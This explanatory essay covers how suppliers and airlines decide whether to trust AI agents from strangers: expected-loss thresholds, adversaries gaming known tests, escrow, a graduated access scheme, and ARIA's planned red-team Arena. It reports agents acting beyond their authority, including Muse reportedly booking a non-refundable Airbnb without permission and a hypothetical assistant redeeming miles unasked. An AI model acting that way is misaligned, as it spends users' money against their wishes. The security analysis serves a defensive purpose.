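In the tubing offer, suppose the usual price is €5,000. The dealer's agent asks eight per cent less, or €4,600, with half in advance. A fraudster would take the €2,300 deposit, and refusing an honest dealer would cost the supplier the €400 saving. The supplier should therefore refuse if the probability of hostility is above 400/2,700, or 14.8%. The table compares this with two other requests, using invented costs:

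| Request | Loss if hostile | Loss if a benign agent is refused | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's public page | €0.05 | €2 | 97.6% |
| Receive a €2,300 deposit | €2,300 | €400 | 14.8% |
| Change the bank account for €20,000 in unpaid invoices | €20,000 | €20 | 0.10% |

An agent with two independent flags can still read the public page. An untested newcomer, with a 1% probability of hostility, could receive the deposit, but an agent with one flag could not. No agent in the example can change the bank account on its own, because even one that has passed the test has a 0.11% probability of being hostile. Little is lost by refusing that change, since it only means that someone phones the dealer on a known number. The same evidence about an agent leads to different decisions in the three rows because the possible losses differ.

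Further checks are most valuable near a threshold. With one flag, paying the deposit would cost the supplier €354 on average and refusing would cost €338. A €20 phone call that settled the question would therefore save more than €300, but the same call would not be worth making before serving a web page.

A fraudster can exploit this rule because he sets the discount. If he offers the tubing at 20% off, the saving rises to €1,000, the deposit falls to €2,000, and the threshold rises to 33%. The supplier would then pay an agent with one flag. Raising the threshold without also reconsidering the probability of fraud is a mistake, because a very cheap offer is more likely to come from someone who never intends to deliver.

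### When the adversary knows the rule

Bayes' rule works well for agents that don't react to the test. A hostile operator who learns how the supplier weighs evidence will change whatever is easiest to change. Suppose 60% of benign agents and 6% of hostile ones have a certain credential. The credential then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which lowers the probability that a once-flagged agent is hostile from 15% to 1.8%. If hostile agents then obtain the credential as often as benign ones, the true ratio becomes 1. A supplier that still uses the old ratio will calculate 1.8% when the right answer is 15%.

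Signals stay useful longer when they are harder for a fraudster to produce than for an honest dealer. A polite message or a new domain is easy for both, while a fraudster who delivered tubing for two years would give up his main source of profit. However, an operator can deliberately build a good record and steal once the deposits are large enough. The supplier can make this less attractive by raising its limit slowly, so that the largest possible theft is always smaller than the future profit the dealer would lose. This works only if an excluded dealer can't easily return under another name.

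Past frequencies also mislead because hostile agents choose where to appear. They may make up 1% of all visitors but 20% of those that ask to change a bank account. An agent in that group that passes the test still has a 2.6% chance of being hostile, about 25 times the figure for all visitors that pass. The supplier should therefore estimate the share of hostile agents separately for each kind of request, and expect it to rise when news spreads that one of its checks is easy to pass.

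The supplier learns little about its false rejections, because it rarely finds out what a refused agent would have done. It can let a small random sample of refused agents place a harmless order, such as one payable on delivery, and record the results. Random extra checks on accepted agents help in the same way and are harder for an operator to plan around. The supplier also needs to know the most it could lose if its estimate is completely wrong.

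### Limiting what a stranger can do

Since classification is so unreliable, the supplier could limit its losses from mistakes by paying the tubing deposit into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. If a fraudster could then cost the supplier only €30 in fees and delay, the threshold for refusal would rise from 14.8% to 93%, and the supplier could deal even with an agent that has two independent flags. Escrow also limits the damage if someone later hijacks an honest dealer's agent.

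The British research agency ARIA applies a similar idea on a larger scale in its £49.8 million programme on agents that deal with untrusted parties. ARIA's *Programme Thesis* (2026) argues that researchers can make progress on coordination even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. The programme funds tools that bind an agent to its promises or let it prove a claim without revealing the underlying data. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an earlier ARIA-funded project on whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own agreements.

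The main objection is that some useful dealings can't be made safe this way. To get an exact quote for a new frame, the supplier has to show the dealer the drawing, and it can't take the drawing back. ARIA hopes that agents will eventually be able to prove they have deleted such data. It acknowledges that the necessary cryptography is not yet practical for many uses, and that secure hardware is practical but offers weaker guarantees. Escrow also needs someone to decide whether the delivered tubing is good enough, and the supplier then has to trust that person instead of the dealer.

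A limit can also transfer the risk to the other side. If the supplier pays only on delivery, the dealer has to cut custom tubing before it knows whether it will be paid, so a dealer that refuses those terms may still be honest. Strict limits are the best protection where they cause little inconvenience, as with read-only access and fixed formats for offers. When one side has to take a risk first, evidence about the other side still matters.

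### What companies did in November 2026

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced a ban on unauthorised personal AI agents, such as Meta's Muse, that book flights for customers. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports United's warning that customers who share their login details with an agent may expose sensitive information and face unintended purchases or account changes. United also argued that automated actions could break federal rules. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *United Airlines tightens controls on third-party AI agents over data, safety risks*, it gave the example of check-in, where a human must confirm that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

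Whether United Airlines allows an AI agent depends on what the agent is trying to do. *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* (Small, 2026) reports that agents can still browse United's website and compare fares but can't complete a purchase, even with the customer's permission. Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* reports that an agent needs United's own authorisation to book, and that United has no authorisation agreements yet. The rule also covers browser extensions and bookings through travel agencies, and United reserves the right to cancel an AI agent's booking without notice. It will honour bookings that AI agents made before 11 November.

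Delta Air Lines has not banned agents. It lets them book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told Bloomberg that the airline can identify agents and watches what they do. "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is," he said of a customer, as quoted by Shaikh in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*. He said Delta would let her check in, apparently through her agent, a step for which United requires a human.

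Other companies are similarly divided:

- **Airlines:** American has signalled that agents can book in some circumstances, Small reports. Southwest shows its flights to ChatGPT users. CBS News describes this as a route to the airline's website, while Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* describes a plugin for booking.
- **Retailers:** Amazon blocks Muse, while Walmart has a partnership with Meta for it, according to CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*.
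- **Banks and travel sites:** JPMorgan Chase blocks agents, Engadget reports. The online travel companies Expedia and Booking are working with OpenAI, according to CNA.

United's rule makes sense if refusing agents costs it little, and for now it probably does. United says agents have not brought it many bookings, and Bastian also described their numbers as modest. According to Uber figures reported by Engadget, agents placed 500 food orders and booked four rides in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million trips and deliveries. If agents come to account for a tenth of United's sales, the same ban will be far more expensive.

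United has commercial reasons for its ban as well as security ones. Engadget quoted its chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying, "I don't want to create another middleman." An industry analyst told CBS News that United wants to keep control of the booking process and avoid the cost of answering agents' flight searches. The ban is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous United thinks agents are.

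Delta's rule shifts the loss from a false acceptance to the customer. Biometric Update describes a hypothetical case from a webinar held by Indicio, which sells digital credentials. Sarah gives an assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares, and it redeems 120,000 miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked for a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account, but the airline sees only the redemption. Under Delta's rule, Sarah would bear the loss, even though the airline could more easily have prevented it, for example by asking her to confirm large redemptions.

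Indicio proposes that Sarah authorise her agent with a credential from a government, bank or airline, which the airline can check and she can revoke. This would help the airline establish whose agent it is, but it would not prevent an authorised agent from making a poor decision. Biometric Update also cites reports that Meta employees who tested Muse complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission. Even a perfect test for hostile intent would not screen out an agent for this kind of error. Meta called the problems the employees raised isolated incidents.

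Enforcing a ban on agents requires recognising them, which is difficult to do without blocking many humans when agents place so few of the orders. Suppose Uber blocked agents using a detector that wrongly flags one human order in 1,000. In the Halloween week, it would have blocked about 320,000 human orders to stop 504 agent orders. Uber can count only the agents it recognises, so the true number may be higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher before most blocked orders came from agents. A confirmation step that humans can complete easily is much safer than an automatic block.

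### A graduated scheme

A verifier can combine limits and classification by giving each agent a level of access that depends on the evidence. For the bicycle supplier, such a scheme might look like this:

| Level | Evidence required | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified (default) | None | Read public pages and submit quotes in a fixed format |
| Recognised | The same key over several dealings, without unexplained flags | Negotiate, and sell goods payable on delivery |
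| Established | A verified owner, clean tests and completed orders | Receive deposits up to a limit that rises slowly |
| Human approval | Confirmation through a separate channel, whatever the agent's level | Change a bank account or receive a payment above the limit |

The default access level matters most, because every new agent starts there and many will never provide enough evidence to leave it. A banned operator can also return to it under a new name. The supplier should therefore allow unclassified agents only what it would allow an agent it knew to be hostile. Letting one agent read a page passes this test, but letting a million agents do so may not, because a million reads at €0.05 each would cost €50,000. The supplier needs to limit the total use by all unclassified agents as well as the use by each one, or an operator with many names can exceed the intended amount.

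The default level lets a new dealer send a quote and earn a first order without putting the supplier's money at risk. Refusing all unclassified agents would be simpler, but then no honest newcomer could build a record. The default level also lets the supplier handle an inconclusive test by keeping the agent at its current level until better evidence arrives.

An agent should lose access faster than it gains it. If the dealer's agent names a new bank account after 30 good orders, the supplier can return the agent to the default level and hold the invoice while someone phones the dealer. This delays an honest dealer by an hour or two, and the supplier doesn't have to decide whether the cause is fraud, hijacking or a real change of bank. The supplier should also repeat its checks before each large payment, because the evidence that raised the agent's level may predate a hijacking.

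Each kind of evidence should be used to permit only the actions it is relevant to. For example, a refundable stake is a reason to pay a larger deposit if the platform uses forfeited stakes to compensate victims, because compensation reduces the supplier's loss. An attested guardrail that filters toxic language is not relevant to that decision. A high total score can hide such differences if it lets an agent make up for an unverified owner with excellent test results.

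A clear record of every permission makes the scheme easier to enforce. A World Bank report recommends that each grant of authority name the person or firm the agent represents, whoever granted the authority, and the agent itself. According to Biometric Update's summary, the grant should also list the permitted acts and their limits, how long it is valid, its current status, and whether the agent may pass the authority on. The supplier can check most of these details with ordinary software before its language model reads the request.

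The supplier needs only the verified owners' cooperation to set all of this up. That is a considerable advantage in open environments, which have no shared framework. A marketplace operator could run the scheme for everyone and use evidence from many buyers, but would then have to protect that evidence from false reports.

### ARIA's Scaling Trust Arena

No published experiment has compared complete access schemes under attack by people who profit from breaking them. ARIA plans to create a setting, the Arena, where this is possible. Its *Scaling Trust* describes the Arena as a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses.

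ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), issued in March to find a company to build the Arena, describes the planned competition. In each challenge, several agents receive a task and a set of security policies, such as a rule against revealing certain data. ARIA scores ordinary participants on utility (how well they complete the task) and security (how well they follow their policies). Red-team agents try only to make others break their policies. ARIA also plans to enter its own basic agent and basic red team for comparison.

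The two scores correspond roughly to the two costs in the access rule. An agent that refuses every stranger gets a perfect security score because it leaks nothing, but it completes no tasks that need a partner. An agent that trusts everyone may complete many tasks and break its policies whenever a red team approaches it. ARIA intends to plot both scores on one graph, which would show how much useful work each scheme gives up for security. It may also score cost and performance across different challenges, so an agent that runs 20 tests before every purchase could lose points for the expense.

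Prizes give the red teams a reason to adapt. The tentative plan sets aside £250,000 per quarter for the active challenges and a £1 million grand prize per season. ARIA can add or retire challenges every quarter, and it wants to publish transcripts and results under an open licence. Researchers could then see whether a signal that identified hostile agents in one quarter still worked in the next, after the red teams had learned about it. The Arena will also need its own access policy, since the request lists false identities on the leaderboard and attempts to steal other teams' code among the threats.

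The request scheduled the launch for October 2026, but ARIA now expects the Arena to open in early 2027. The design has also changed from the request's plan, which was to start with a digital arena and add physical elements later. An initial specification is available for comment, but ARIA still has to settle the exact scoring with its partners, and there are no competition results yet.

Once the Arena has results, some will apply to real marketplaces more easily than others. It could provide good estimates of how often a given test flags benign agents and hostile ones, including hostile agents that have prepared for the test. It can't show what share of the agents contacting a bicycle supplier are hostile, because its organisers decide how many red teams take part. The supplier will have to estimate that share from its own dealings.
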